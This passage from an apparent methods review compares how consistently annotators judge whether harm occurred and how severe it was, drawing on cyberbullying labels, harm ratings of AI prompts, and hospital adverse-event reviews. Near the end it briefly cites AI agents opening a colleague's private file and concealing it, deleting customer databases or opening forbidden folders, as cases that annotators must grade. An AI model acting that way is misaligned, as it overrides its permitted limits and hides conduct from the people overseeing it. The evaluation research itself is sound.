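Researchers have collected far more severity grades for short texts than for agent runs. The Instagram corpus that Bisharat and colleagues studied contains 533,090 judgments, while the crowd workers who re-annotated the Jiminy Cricket games made 1,050. Larger samples make agreement figures more precise. But few studies of text asked the same people about presence and severity as separate questions, so most comparisons of agreement on presence with agreement on severity are still indirect.

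### How majority voting shaped the Instagram figures

The comments came from 430 Instagram threads from 2013 to 2015, each with at least one cyberbullying comment. Five crowd workers judged each comment in its thread, using a rubric with one example comment for each grade. The rubric defined mild cyberbullying as mildly offensive language that attacks or embarrasses someone, and moderate cyberbullying as intense offensive language that includes attacks on beliefs or core values. Severe cyberbullying included threats, blackmail and stalking.

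At least three of the five workers labeled 11,310 of the 106,618 comments (10.6%) as cyberbullying. The team excluded 1,757 of these because no single severity grade had the most votes, which left 9,553. These selection rules help explain why ordinal alpha was 0.32 for the whole corpus but, among the 9,553 comments, was 0.19 for severity and 0.09 when "not cyberbullying" votes were included.

The 0.32 mostly reflects agreement on presence, as ordinal alpha tends to when most votes are zeros, so alpha for presence alone would probably be similar. The team released all five labels for every comment, so anyone can calculate the exact figure.

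Two selection rules affect the severity alpha of 0.19, in opposite directions. Dropping the comments with no leading grade raised alpha by removing some of the worst disagreements about severity. Keeping only comments that a majority called cyberbullying lowered it, by a large amount, because it narrowed the range of badness. If alpha for presence is 0.32 and 15% of votes are for cyberbullying, then under the threshold model the badness that two workers sense would correlate at only about 0.2 over the comments that both flag, which is almost exactly what the team found. The fall from 0.32 to 0.19 is therefore poor evidence that workers judged severity less reliably than presence, since it would also happen if they judged both equally well.

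Adding a zero to the severity scale lowered alpha from 0.19 to 0.09 here, although it usually raises agreement because annotators agree on many of the zeros. The set contains no comment with three or more "not cyberbullying" votes, so every such vote in the set disagrees with at least three others. On comments chosen this way, alpha for presence can't exceed 0.25, however well the workers agreed on the whole corpus, and it would be slightly negative if equal numbers of comments had five, four and three votes for cyberbullying. The 0.09 comes mostly from the selection rule, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the workers' agreement on severity.

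Unanimity among five people is a strict test, and the workers reached it on only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments. Agreement looks much better when measured by the share of votes that went to each comment's most common grade, which the published vote patterns imply was about 62% on average. The unanimity test also counts some disagreement about whether cyberbullying occurred as disagreement about its severity. For example, 662 comments fail the test because two workers saw no cyberbullying, although the other three saw it and gave it the same grade.

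### Which items divide annotators

The Instagram workers agreed best on the worst comments:

| Most common grade | Comments | All five chose it | At least four chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild** | 5,137 | 2.4% | 22% |
| **Moderate** | 3,929 | 4.9% | 28% |
| **Severe** | 487 | 16.2% | 45% |

This may be because the rubric defines severe cyberbullying by kinds of act, such as threats and blackmail, while the line between mild and moderate depends on how intense the language feels. The severe comments also produced some of the widest disagreements. When most workers graded a comment severe, 27% of the dissenting severity votes were mild. When most graded it mild, 96% of the dissenting severity votes were moderate and hardly any were severe. Bisharat and colleagues suggest that the severe group mixes comments that everyone recognises with a smaller set that some workers find harmless. They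 can't rule out careless votes, because the data don't identify the workers.

They also attribute the remaining disagreement to the subjectivity of the task and not to vague instructions, since the workers had a rubric with examples. But the rubric had only one example per grade, which is too few to rule out vague instructions. A vicious insult about someone's looks is more than mildly offensive but doesn't attack a belief or core value, so two careful workers could easily grade it differently. Workers disagreed most about comments attacking someone's gender and least about political comments. The rubric's only example of a moderate comment was a political insult, so workers may have had something to compare political comments with but nothing similar for comments about gender, although the team didn't test this.

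In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement across the whole range from harmless to harmful by asking 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts to an AI assistant from 0 to 100. The example given for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for ways to traffic children across borders. A language model had written the prompts at 11 intended levels of harm, from 0.0 to 1.0. These levels roughly matched people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.59. People disagreed most about prompts written at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided them was a question about which objects academic papers most often document in self-harm incidents.

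The scale explains part of this pattern. If a prompt's average rating is near 0 or 100, its ratings can't spread far. The two ends also had very few prompts because the team wanted borderline cases. It aimed to put 79% of prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8 and only 1%, or one or two prompts, at each end.

A wide spread in the middle can also reflect disagreement about either whether a prompt is harmful or how harmful it is. If half the raters give it 0 and the other half give it 80, they disagree about whether it is harmful, but if their ratings run evenly from 40 to 90, they disagree only about how harmful it is. The team measured spread with variance and with entropy, which is higher when ratings are less concentrated. Neither measure distinguishes these two cases, and the raters gave no yes/no label that would.

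### Strictness, or different ideas of what is worse

Annotators may agree less on severity only because some use higher numbers than others. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) offers this explanation for a dataset of chatbot replies. Workers read a question and a chatbot's reply, then wrote a "rule of thumb" that the reply followed or broke, such as "It is wrong to kill your significant other". They graded how serious it is to break the rule, from 1 (fine) to 5 (worst), estimated how many people worldwide would agree with the rule, recorded whether the reply agreed with it, and chose the moral foundations it involved, such as care or fairness.

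New annotators then rated the rules without seeing the conversations, with three annotators per rule. Intraclass correlations for the four kinds of judgment ranged from 0.42 to 0.72. Krippendorff's alpha was lower for severity and worldwide agreement than for the other two. Ziems and colleagues expected this because annotators may calibrate five-point scales differently.

That guess is reasonable, but the study's other results suggest it isn't the whole explanation. People's severity ratings correlated at only 0.30 with the reference ratings. A consistent difference in strictness between two people doesn't lower the correlation between their ratings, so a value this low suggests people also ranked the rules differently. The evidence isn't decisive, because pooling ratings from workers of different strictness also lowers the correlation.

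The task also left annotators to imagine many of the details. One of the corpus's rules is "Breaking the law is wrong", which covers both parking offences and murder. An annotator who thinks of parking offences and one who thinks of murder will give very different grades, even if they agree about both offences.

The team's best language model predicted the reference severity ratings better than people did, with a correlation of 0.59. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can beat a single annotator simply by leaving out that annotator's noise. For example, if two people's ratings correlate at 0.30, a perfect estimate of their shared judgment would correlate at √0.30, or about 0.55, with either person's ratings.

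*DisaBench* has better evidence for the strictness explanation. Its four annotators' median harmfulness ratings for 175 prompts ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their rankings of the 12 harm categories correlated at 0.99. They apparently agreed on which categories were worse but not on where to put them on the scale.

Annotators can agree on categories and still disagree on individual prompts, because each category contains between 10 and 32 prompts and averaging over them cancels much of the disagreement about any one of them. The near-perfect correlation is also hard to reconcile with the team's observation that each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories that matched their own disability, unless those personal differences were too small to reorder the categories.

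The prompts also received three severity grades, each mild, moderate or severe, for how quickly someone would need to respond, how serious the legal consequences would be, and how much harm a person would suffer. The team graded these separately because they can differ. For example, dangerous medical advice may break no law, and denying someone a vote may put nobody in physical danger. This is a sensible design, because a single grade would hide disagreements about which kind of severity matters.

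The alphas for harmfulness (0.632) and for the three severity grades (0.43 to 0.56) are hard to compare, even as two sets of graded ratings, because the scales had different numbers of levels and the paper doesn't state which distance function it used for alpha. The severity scales also had no level below mild, but 81 of the 175 prompts were ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. It is unclear what agreement on the severity of that question's legal consequences would mean.

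*PluriHarms* suggests that people differ in fairly stable ways in how they rate prompts. Li, Mire and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points out of 100, compared with 25.4 when it had only the group's average ratings. So at least some of the disagreement comes from a person's own habits of judgment rather than random error. Demographic and psychological traits accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact, so strict annotators may have few of these traits in common. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, accounted for 27.3%.

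### When a yes/no label is the hard part

The *DisaBench* annotators also labelled 525 responses from three language models as harmful or safe, with two of the four judging each response. Kappa averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. The published percentages imply that both annotators called 67 responses harmful and 315 safe, and that they split on the other 143. Both therefore saw harm in about a third of the 210 responses that at least one of them called harmful.

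The low kappa isn't comparable with the severity alphas, which measure agreement about prompts rather than responses. A prompt's severity was only weakly correlated (0.11) with whether the response was harmful. A model can politely refuse an appalling request, or give a dangerous answer to a harmless one, such as telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is cooked.

Among the kinds of harm, annotators agreed best on physical harm and stereotyping, and worst on pity (kappa 0.09) and erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it matters. These two values come from only about 30 responses each, so they are very imprecise. Annotators disagreed most often in two other categories, on 33% of responses about denying human rights and 33% of those giving advice about identity. Kappa and the rate of disagreement can rank categories differently when annotators see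 harm more often in some categories than in others.

The team thinks people with disabilities really do disagree about what counts as pity or erasure, since the same rubric produced good agreement on physical harm. That is plausible, and it matters for the common claim about severity, because a yes/no question is easy only when most items are clear cases. Judging whether a response is patronising may be harder than judging which of two injuries is worse.

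A fifth rater, who had experience probing models for failures but no experience of living with a disability, settled the 143 disagreements and judged 57 of those responses harmful. This raised the share of harmful responses from 17.5%, which counted only responses that the first two annotators agreed were harmful, to 23.6%.

### When intensity gets the higher coefficient

The usual pattern appears to reverse in work by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*. Three annotators read 229 one-sentence descriptions of acts. They assigned each act to one of five moral categories (care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity) and graded its intensity from −2 for extreme wrongs to +2 for exceptional virtue. Alpha was higher for intensity, but the raw figures point the other way:

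| | Moral category | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs of annotators who matched** | 92.1% | 88.8% |
| **Acts on which all three matched** | 202 of 229 | 191 of 229 |
| **Acts that someone flagged as ambiguous** | 15 | 33 |
| **Krippendorff's alpha** | 0.895 (nominal) | 0.948 (ordinal) |

The ordinal alpha for intensity counts near misses as partial agreement, while the nominal alpha for moral category does not. With five grades, chance agreement is at least 20%, so a nominal alpha for intensity could be no higher than about 0.86, which is below the 0.895 for moral category. Intensity has the higher alpha only because near misses count as partial agreement.

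Neither judgment matches the ones at issue for agent violations. Deciding whether an act concerns fairness or loyalty is different from deciding whether it was wrong. The intensity scale runs from very good to very bad, so it combines whether an act was good or bad with how good or bad it was. Some of its easiest distinctions are between opposites, such as poisoning a neighbour's dog and rescuing someone from a fire. Only the choice between −1 and −2 would measure severity among wrongs, and Zhang and colleagues don't report agreement on it. They also added 80 acts to fill the two ends of the scale. A wide spread of acts raises alpha, for the same reason that a narrow one lowered it for the Instagram comments.

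A second experiment is closer to judging an agent's trajectory, which may contain several good and bad acts. Twenty-five people compared pairs of imaginary individuals, each with two past acts, and chose the morally better one. Language models had already made the same comparisons. When one individual had clearly stronger virtues than the other, 91.2% of people's choices matched the models' preferred answer. When one had an extreme virtue and a minor wrong and the other had two minor virtues, only 62.4% matched, and any two people agreed with each other between 49% and 58% of the time, which is close to chance. The annotators in the first experiment had agreed closely on single acts, so the difficulty here seems to lie in weighing acts against each other. Annotators who give one severity grade to a whole trajectory have to do the same.

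### Predicting how the votes will split

If annotators disagree this much about severity, a moderator may learn more from the split of votes than from the most common grade. A moderator might respond differently to three votes for moderate and two for severe than to five votes for moderate. Bisharat and colleagues based their Instagram study on this idea and tested whether language models could predict the split.

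Their models took a comment and the five comments before it as input and gave a probability to each severity grade. The team compared these probabilities with the actual shares of votes using the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences, so 0 is perfect. Because five votes are a small sample, even a model that predicted exactly how the whole pool of workers would vote could average no better than about 0.069.

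| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| **Model trained on the winning grades** | 0.294 |
| **The same model with its overconfidence reduced by one fitted number** | 0.182 |
| **The same model with a 12-number correction fitted to the vote shares** | 0.144 |
| **Model retrained on the vote shares, with a 12-number correction** | 0.137 |
| **Best possible** | 0.069 |

Most of the improvement came without retraining. The original model often predicted the winning grade correctly but gave it far too high a probability, and simple corrections to the probabilities removed much of the error. Accuracy barely reflected either the problem or the improvement. The team compared 11 systems on accuracy, and the best five had F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.70, so someone choosing among them by accuracy wouldn't notice how far a model's probabilities were from the votes.

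The result partly replicated on two other datasets, one of ironic text and one of abuse towards chatbots. Reducing overconfidence helped on both, and retraining on the vote shares helped a little more. The 12-number correction did no better than the single-number correction on the irony data and slightly worse on the abuse data. On the Instagram comments, the correction worked equally well when the team fitted it to one vote per comment, so a company could use labels it already has instead of paying for five labels on every comment.

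Retraining on the vote shares brought no clear benefit on the 487 severe comments. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to which comments would divide people. Its correlation with human disagreement was only about 0.12, and the corrections hardly changed that. A model can therefore be well calibrated over thousands of comments and still be little help to a moderator in judging whether a particular comment is contentious.

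The vote shares also leave out every "not cyberbullying" vote. A comment with three votes for mild and two for "not cyberbullying" enters the data as unanimously mild. The method keeps disagreement about severity but discards disagreement about whether a comment is cyberbullying, which a moderator deciding whether to act would want to see first.

### How far the figures can be compared

None of the five studies reports a matched pair of agreement figures for presence and severity on the same items.

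| Study | Items | Presence measure | Severity measure | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bisharat and colleagues** | 106,618 Instagram comments, 9,553 of them for severity | None alone; full-scale ordinal alpha 0.32 | Ordinal alpha 0.19 | No: different sets of comments, and the 0.32 includes severity |
| ***DisaBench*** | 175 prompts and 525 responses | Mean kappa 0.31, on responses | Alpha 0.43–0.56, on prompts | No: different items and statistics |
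| **Ziems and colleagues** | Moral rules about chatbot replies | None; the closest is whether a reply agrees with a rule | Lower alpha than for that question | Only loosely: severity describes breaking the rule in general, not the reply |
| **Zhang and colleagues** | 229 described acts | None; nominal alpha 0.895 for moral category | Ordinal alpha 0.948 for intensity, good acts included | No: category isn't presence, and the alphas differ in type |
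| **Li, Mire and colleagues** | 150 prompts | None | Widest spread at harm levels 0.4–0.8 | No: ratings from 0 to 100 only |

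## Agreement studies of harm to patients

Researchers who study hospital safety often ask the same reviewers whether a patient was harmed and how severe the harm was. The reviewers work from medical charts, which are long and mostly routine, like agent trajectories, and a reader has to search them for anything that went wrong. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* describes a typical procedure. Nurses screen each chart for warning signs and pass those with a possible problem to physicians. The physicians decide whether the patient was harmed, then rate from 1 to 6 how likely it is that care caused the harm. If the rating is 4 or higher, the harm counts as an adverse event, and the physicians grade its severity on a published scale and judge whether it was preventable.

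An adverse event needn't involve a mistake, because a patient can react badly to the right drug at the right dose. Judging whether the event was preventable is closer to judging whether an agent broke a rule. Reviewers in medical studies often agree less on whether an adverse event occurred, and on whether it was preventable, than on how severe it was.

### Two expert teams and 25 patients

The clearest reversal of the common claim comes from *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* (Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues, 2013), a study of harm from drugs in 250 Dutch patients aged 65 or over. It included harm from the lack of a drug that a patient should have received. Nurses and pharmacy students copied chart data onto a structured form and ticked any triggers on a list, such as certain drugs or abnormal laboratory results. A physician and a pharmacist then read everything independently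 and met to agree on a list of events. Together they judged how certain each event's link to a drug was, whether a medication error had caused the event, and how severe it was on a five-level scale from mild to fatal.

To test the method, a second physician and pharmacist reviewed 25 patients whom the first team had also reviewed. Both teams consisted of senior specialists, and the second team had training in the method. The first team also reviewed 25 patients again a year later. The number of matching judgments can be worked out from the published percentages:

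| Judgment | Matches between teams | Kappa between teams (95% interval) | Kappa, first team a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whether an event occurred** | 35 of 50 | 0.24 (−0.05 to 0.53) | 0.74 |
| **Certainty of the cause (three levels)** | 19 of 29 | 0.19 (−0.11 to 0.49) | 0.67 |
| **Preventable or not** | 20 of 29 | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.71) | 0.68 |
| **Severity (two levels)** | 27 of 29 | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.0) | 0.93 |

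The 29 events are those that both teams found. The researchers merged the five severity levels into two: mild or moderate, and severe or worse.

The intervals are very wide, and the one for presence includes zero. The two intervals still don't overlap, so chance in which patients were sampled is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals show, because standard intervals treat events as independent and many of these events happened to the same patients.

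### Finding an event and attributing it to a drug

The first team listed 37 events and the second 36, so neither was much stricter than the other. Each team listed several events that the other didn't.

Some of the difference between the teams probably arose in the search for events. The teams agreed on 9 of the 11 events that involved a trigger on the form, but on only 20 of the other 33. The two experts on the first team also often noticed different events. Of the 118 events they both accepted after discussion, across all 250 patients, the physician alone had spotted 32 and the pharmacist alone 28. Each had therefore missed or passed over about a quarter of them.

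Attributing harm to treatment is also difficult when reviewers don't have to find the harm themselves. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, gave 30 physicians the same 319 short reports of patients who had become worse after leaving hospital. The physicians only had to judge whether medical care was the cause, but the median kappa between pairs of them was 0.26. One physician blamed care in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. All 30 agreed in only seven cases, each time that care was not to blame. The physicians' experience, country and attitude to patient safety didn't significantly predict their ratings.

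The Dutch kappa for presence is also low because of how the study counted cases without an event. There is no natural way to count events that didn't happen. The published percentages imply that the study counted only six cases in which both teams found nothing, apparently one for each patient without an event. Patients in the full study took 11 drugs on average. If the study had instead counted each drug taken by the 25 patients as a separate case, with at most one event per drug, the teams would have agreed that about 231 drugs did no harm, and the same lists of events would have given a kappa of 0.76 rather than 0.24.

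Positive agreement avoids this problem because it ignores the cases in which neither team found anything. It is twice the number of shared events divided by the total on both lists, which gives 58/73, or 79%. The corresponding figures for the two severity levels are 91% and 94%. Agreement is still higher on severity, but the gap is much smaller than with kappa. Studies of agents have the same problem if annotators mark individual violations, since kappa can change a lot depending on whether an uneventful run counts as one case or as fifty harmless steps.

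### Why the teams agreed on severity

Klopotowska and colleagues attribute the agreement on severity to their scale, the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events, which has explicit criteria for many types of event. In version 3, for example, a blood potassium level between 2.5 and 3.0 mmol/L is severe, and a lower level is life-threatening. Two reviewers who find the same laboratory result have little room to disagree about its severity, and 52 of the 118 events consisted only of abnormal laboratory values. They attribute the low agreement on whether an event occurred to subjective judgment, since both teams were equally senior.

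The best support for their explanation is the comparison with preventability. The teams judged severity and preventability for the same 29 events, with two possible answers for each, and agreed on severity for 27 events but on preventability for only 20. Neither the search nor the choice of events can explain that gap. Reviewers also had written standards for preventability, in national and local treatment guidelines. But they still had to decide how a guideline applied to an old patient with several diseases, while the severity scale often refers to something already in the chart.

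Other features of the study also favoured higher agreement on severity. Merging five levels into two hid any disagreement within each merged level, and the paper gives no kappa for the original scale. The 29 events were split fairly evenly between the two merged levels, which favours a high kappa. The severity figure leaves out the 15 events that only one team found. If those were less clear cases, the teams might have disagreed more about their severity.

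The 0.85 therefore shows that two expert teams can reliably separate serious drug harm from milder harm once they agree that harm occurred, but not that they could apply all five grades equally well.

### Presence and severity in other chart reviews

In most studies, reviewers agreed better on whether an adverse event occurred than the Dutch teams did. Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues (2016), in *Measurement of patient safety*, pooled 24 studies that used one of two established methods of chart review. The average kappa for this judgment was 0.65 with the Global Trigger Tool, which limits review to 20 minutes per chart, and 0.55 with the slower Harvard method. The lowest kappa in any study was 0.34. Agreement was higher in studies with five or fewer reviewers (0.80) than in those with more (0.52 to 0.54), perhaps because small groups work more closely together and come to share a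 view of what counts as harm.

The review has a pooled kappa of 0.48 for preventability but none for severity, so it doesn't show whether presence or severity is harder to judge. Under the Harvard method, presence also depends partly on severity, because an injury counts as an adverse event only if it prolonged the hospital stay or led to disability or death. Two reviewers who disagree about whether an injury was severe enough to meet that condition are therefore counted as disagreeing about presence.

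*Application of the emergency medical services trigger tool to measure adverse events* reports agreement on both whether an adverse event occurred and how severe the harm was, using the same ambulance records. Two reviewers checked 710 records for each of several triggers. For the trigger that caused the most disagreement, kappa was 0.46 for whether there was an adverse event, 0.50 for whether there was harm, and 0.43 for the category of harm, calculated on the full severity scale.

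The counts behind these kappas show that the reviewers disagreed about whether there was harm in 87 records and about its category in 102. If every disagreement about harm also counted as one about its category, only 15 of the 102 were about severity alone. The kappa for harm implies that both reviewers saw harm in about 55 to 58 records, so they chose the same category in roughly three quarters of them. That figure isn't corrected for chance, but it suggests that most of the disagreement was about whether harm occurred rather than how severe it was. The researchers blamed the disagreements mainly on illegible records.

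### The same events on two severity scales

Agreement on severity can also depend heavily on the scale. Mirza, Deyo and colleagues (2006), in *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery*, had three surgeons and an anaesthesiologist independently rate 141 problems in 53 patients. The reviewers read a short account of each problem. Other staff had found the problems, mostly by reading medical records every day. The surgeons themselves had reported only 18% of the problems that the study recorded.

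| Judgment | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Main cause, from 18 categories** | Kappa | 0.35 |
| **Preventability, three levels** | Weighted kappa | 0.44 |
| **Severity, scale based on a hospital accreditor's policy** | Weighted kappa | 0.33 |
| **Severity, new 11-point score** | ICC | 0.74 |

The scale based on the accreditor's policy mixed the quality of care with the effect on the patient, and actual harm with potential harm. The new score covered only the effect on the patient and separated actual harm from potential harm. Mirza and colleagues think this separation made the ratings more reliable.

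The two severity figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is a weighted kappa with unstated weights and the other is an ICC. The paper also doesn't specify whether the ICC describes one reviewer's score or the average of four, which would give a higher figure. Averaging probably doesn't explain the high ICC, because its 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.79 is almost exactly what a single-rating ICC would produce with 141 cases and four raters. The choice of weights may account for some of the 0.41 gap between the two figures, but in the earlier examples quadratic weights gave a kappa only about 0.13 higher than linear ones, so the change of scale probably had a real effect on agreement.

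The study doesn't report agreement on whether a problem occurred. The judgment closest to a violation label is whether a problem involved an error, and kappa for the "no error" category was at least 0.61. Depending on the severity scale, the same reviewers' agreement about severity was either much lower than their agreement about the absence of error or perhaps somewhat higher.

### Thousands of managers and nine scenarios

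Agreement was lower in tests of a widely used general scale, the Common Format Harm Scale, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes for reports of safety incidents. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales in rating patient safety* (2015) tested two versions using written scenarios. Version 1.1 was sent to 921 hospital managers who used an online reporting system, and version 1.2 to 13,280. Kappa was 0.51 for version 1.1 and 0.47 for version 1.2, or 0.58 among more experienced raters. With either version, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on a single score for three of the nine scenarios.

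With version 1.1, managers had trouble separating "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm". A patient who needs extra treatment and then recovers could seem to fit both. With version 1.2, they confused moderate harm with mild or severe harm. Nine scenarios are too few to be a broad sample of hospital incidents, even with thousands of respondents.

Anatchkova, Harik and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, tested the AHRQ scale on a much wider range of cases. Nine physicians, nurses and pharmacists rated 400 case descriptions, 50 for each of eight types of event, such as falls and infections. Kappa was again 0.51, calculated with a version that treats all grades as equally likely by chance. The scale had five grades, from no harm to death, so this kappa means that pairs of raters chose the same grade about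 61% of the time. They agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm.

Most of the variation in the ratings came from differences between cases, and much less came from differences in how strict the raters were. By contrast, the physicians in Forster and colleagues' study differed greatly in how readily they blamed medical care. The two studies used different cases and raters, but together they suggest that clinicians agree more on how badly a patient fared than on how much evidence is needed to say what caused it.

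Raters who agree only moderately can still produce usable grades if several of them rate each case. Walsh, Harik and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Harm in Health Care*, estimated that a single rater would put about 5% of reviews for severe harm in the wrong category, and that adding a second rater greatly improved reliability. Pharmacists were slightly more consistent than other clinicians, so two pharmacists could replace three physicians without loss of precision.

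### Applying the medical results to agents

Clinical severity often depends on something observable, such as a laboratory value, an extra treatment or a death. Some harm by agents is equally easy to observe, such as deleting a customer database or sending money to the wrong account. Annotators can grade these violations by how many records or how much money was lost, and they should agree about as well as clinicians do.

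In the private-file case, the colleague lost nothing, so both readers would probably give a low grade on a scale limited to actual harm. They would agree only because the scale ignores the concealment, which may be what the developer most needs to know about. Agent tests also often take place in simulated workplaces, where no real customer or colleague can be harmed. Annotators then have to grade what could have happened, and the spine reviewers agreed poorly when their scale mixed potential harm with actual harm. The Dutch kappa of 0.85 is therefore a poor guide to agreement on severity in simulated tests.

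Only some of what makes it hard to judge whether a patient was harmed also applies to judging whether an agent committed a violation. Physicians have to decide whether a drug or a disease made a patient worse, while an agent's log usually shows which command changed which file. Searching a long record is hard in both fields, as Do and colleagues' results suggest for coding agents.

Disagreement about fault may transfer more directly to the annotation of agents. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018) reports a kappa of 0.64 for whether an adverse event had occurred, but only 0.32 for whether it was potentially preventable. Annotators of agents face a similar question whenever a rule leaves room for judgment, such as one that forbids "unnecessary" access to private files. A precise rule, such as a list of folders the agent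 must not open, would make the question much easier than most judgments about medical error.

Reviewers can also confuse bad conduct with harm. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners and the research team agreed in 69% of 335 cases on whether there was avoidable harm, with a kappa of 0.37. The practitioners often reported harm where the researchers saw substandard care that had hurt nobody. Annotators face the same problem when an agent opens a forbidden file and finds it empty, and they need to know whether to record a violation, a harm or both.

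## Effects of written definitions, anchor examples and training

Klopotowska and colleagues credited the Dutch teams' high agreement on severity to their scale, which lists explicit criteria for many kinds of event. If they were right, a team grading agents could raise agreement by writing better definitions, showing annotators sample cases or training them. Experiments suggest all three can work, although the best evidence comes from yes/no labels and ratings of managers, not from severity grades.

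### How an anchor example could work

An anchor example is a sample case that a team gives its annotators to define what a grade means. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to a related survey method, describes measurement as comparing an object with a standard. The anchor example serves as that standard for annotators.

Anchor examples would resolve the disagreement between annotators C and D, who both sense badness without error but move from grade 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 at different points. Suppose the team shows them a violation with a badness of 2.5, graded 1, and another with a badness of 4.5, graded 2. C already grades both that way, but D has been grading them 2 and 3 and has to raise both thresholds. If D raises them no further than necessary, C and D will give the same grade to all five violations in the earlier table, without either changing their mind about which violations are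 worse.

Examples of this kind can't help annotators who already share thresholds but make random errors in judging how bad a case is. They also do little for annotators who rank cases differently. Suppose two annotators' grades vary equally and correlate at 0.80, but their averages are one standard deviation apart. Over many items, closing that gap raises quadratic kappa from 0.53 to 0.80. If their grades correlate at 0.30, closing the same gap raises kappa only from 0.20 to 0.30.

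Psychologists use "anchoring" differently, to mean the effect of an irrelevant number on a judgment. In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimates were 25% and 45%, respectively, even though the wheel carried no information about Africa. Anchor examples are meant to give annotators the information they need, but a bad one can also skew their judgments.

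### Detailed rules for a yes/no label

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran the clearest experiment on written rules, reported in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

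| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **Give your personal view** | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| **Apply a short definition of hate speech** | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| **Apply detailed guidelines** | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't improve agreement. Annotators who had it disagreed about much the same posts as those giving their own view, so they probably relied on their own views too. The figures imply that the rarer label made up about a fifth of the answers in every group, so prevalence doesn't explain the higher kappa with detailed guidelines. The experiment tested the guidelines as a whole, so it doesn't show which part of them raised agreement.

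Uneven written definitions complicate the common claim that annotators agree less on severity than on whether a violation occurred. If a team gives its annotators several pages on what counts as a violation and one line on each severity grade, they will probably agree less on severity, but the difference in detail could explain much of the gap. A fair comparison needs equally detailed rules for both judgments.

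### Severity grades without definitions

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) had people grade severity with almost no guidance when evaluating *Farsight*, a tool that helps people building AI applications think of ways their applications could hurt someone. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI scored 989 imagined harms, with three raters per harm. They rated, on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", statements that the harm was likely and that it would severely affect the person concerned. The raters had no example harms to show what each answer meant.

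The average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood. One imagined harm, damage to a journalist's reputation from a wrong summary of an article, received severity scores of 1, 3 and 4.

Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the raters' different backgrounds and knowledge, and doubt that more or better raters would solve it. The missing definitions are at least as plausible a cause, since "strongly agree" could mean that the harm is very severe or that the rater is very sure it is severe. The descriptions also left out relevant facts, such as how wrong the summary was and how many people read it. The harms probably varied little in severity too, because the people who imagined them were told to look for the most severe ones. No group of raters had anchors, so the study can't show how much anchors would have helped.

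The Farsight team averaged three severity ratings of each harm to compare Farsight with other tools. If the ICC of 0.09 is for a single rater, the average of three has a reliability of only about 0.23. The team found no significant effect of its tools on the severity of the harms people thought of, but scores this noisy could easily have hidden one.

### A severity scale for newborn babies

Doctors have tested severity definitions more directly. The Neonatal Adverse Event Severity Scale has a general table for any harm to a newborn and separate tables for 35 common diagnoses. All the tables grade events from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). The general table defines a severe event by broad signs such as major changes in the baby's behaviour or care. The table for apnoea, in which a baby stops breathing, is much more concrete. An episode that ends by itself is grade 1, one that responds to stimulation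 or a brief increase in oxygen is grade 2, and one that requires urgent intubation is grade 4.

Salaets, Lacaze-Masmonteil and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, tested it in intensive care units in Belgium, Japan, Canada and the United States. Two observers in each unit independently graded 30 events using only the generic table of the Common Terminology Criteria, the scale from the Dutch drug study. They then had 30 minutes of training, with worked examples, and graded 30 new events using the neonatal scale. The ICC measures absolute agreement for a single rating:

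| Events | Exact matches, before and after | ICC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **All (120 in each phase)** | 56%, 63% | 0.66, 0.69 |
| **Diagnosis has its own table (85, then 86)** | 59%, 66% | 0.65, 0.80 |
| **General table only (35, then 34)** | 49%, 56% | 0.70, 0.32 |

Salaets and colleagues report that the overall rise was modest but statistically significant, with an interval of 1.005 to 1.146 for the ratio of the two ICCs. That interval looks too narrow. With 120 events, an ICC near 0.7 has a margin of error of about ±0.10, and the two phases used different events, so a rise of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The rise to 0.80 and the fall to 0.32 are better supported, but each change is only about twice its standard error.

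The design also makes it hard to say what caused any improvement. Every observer used the generic scale first and then received training along with the new scale, so practice, training and better definitions could each have contributed. The team suspects that observers were unusually careful at the start because they knew they were being studied, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

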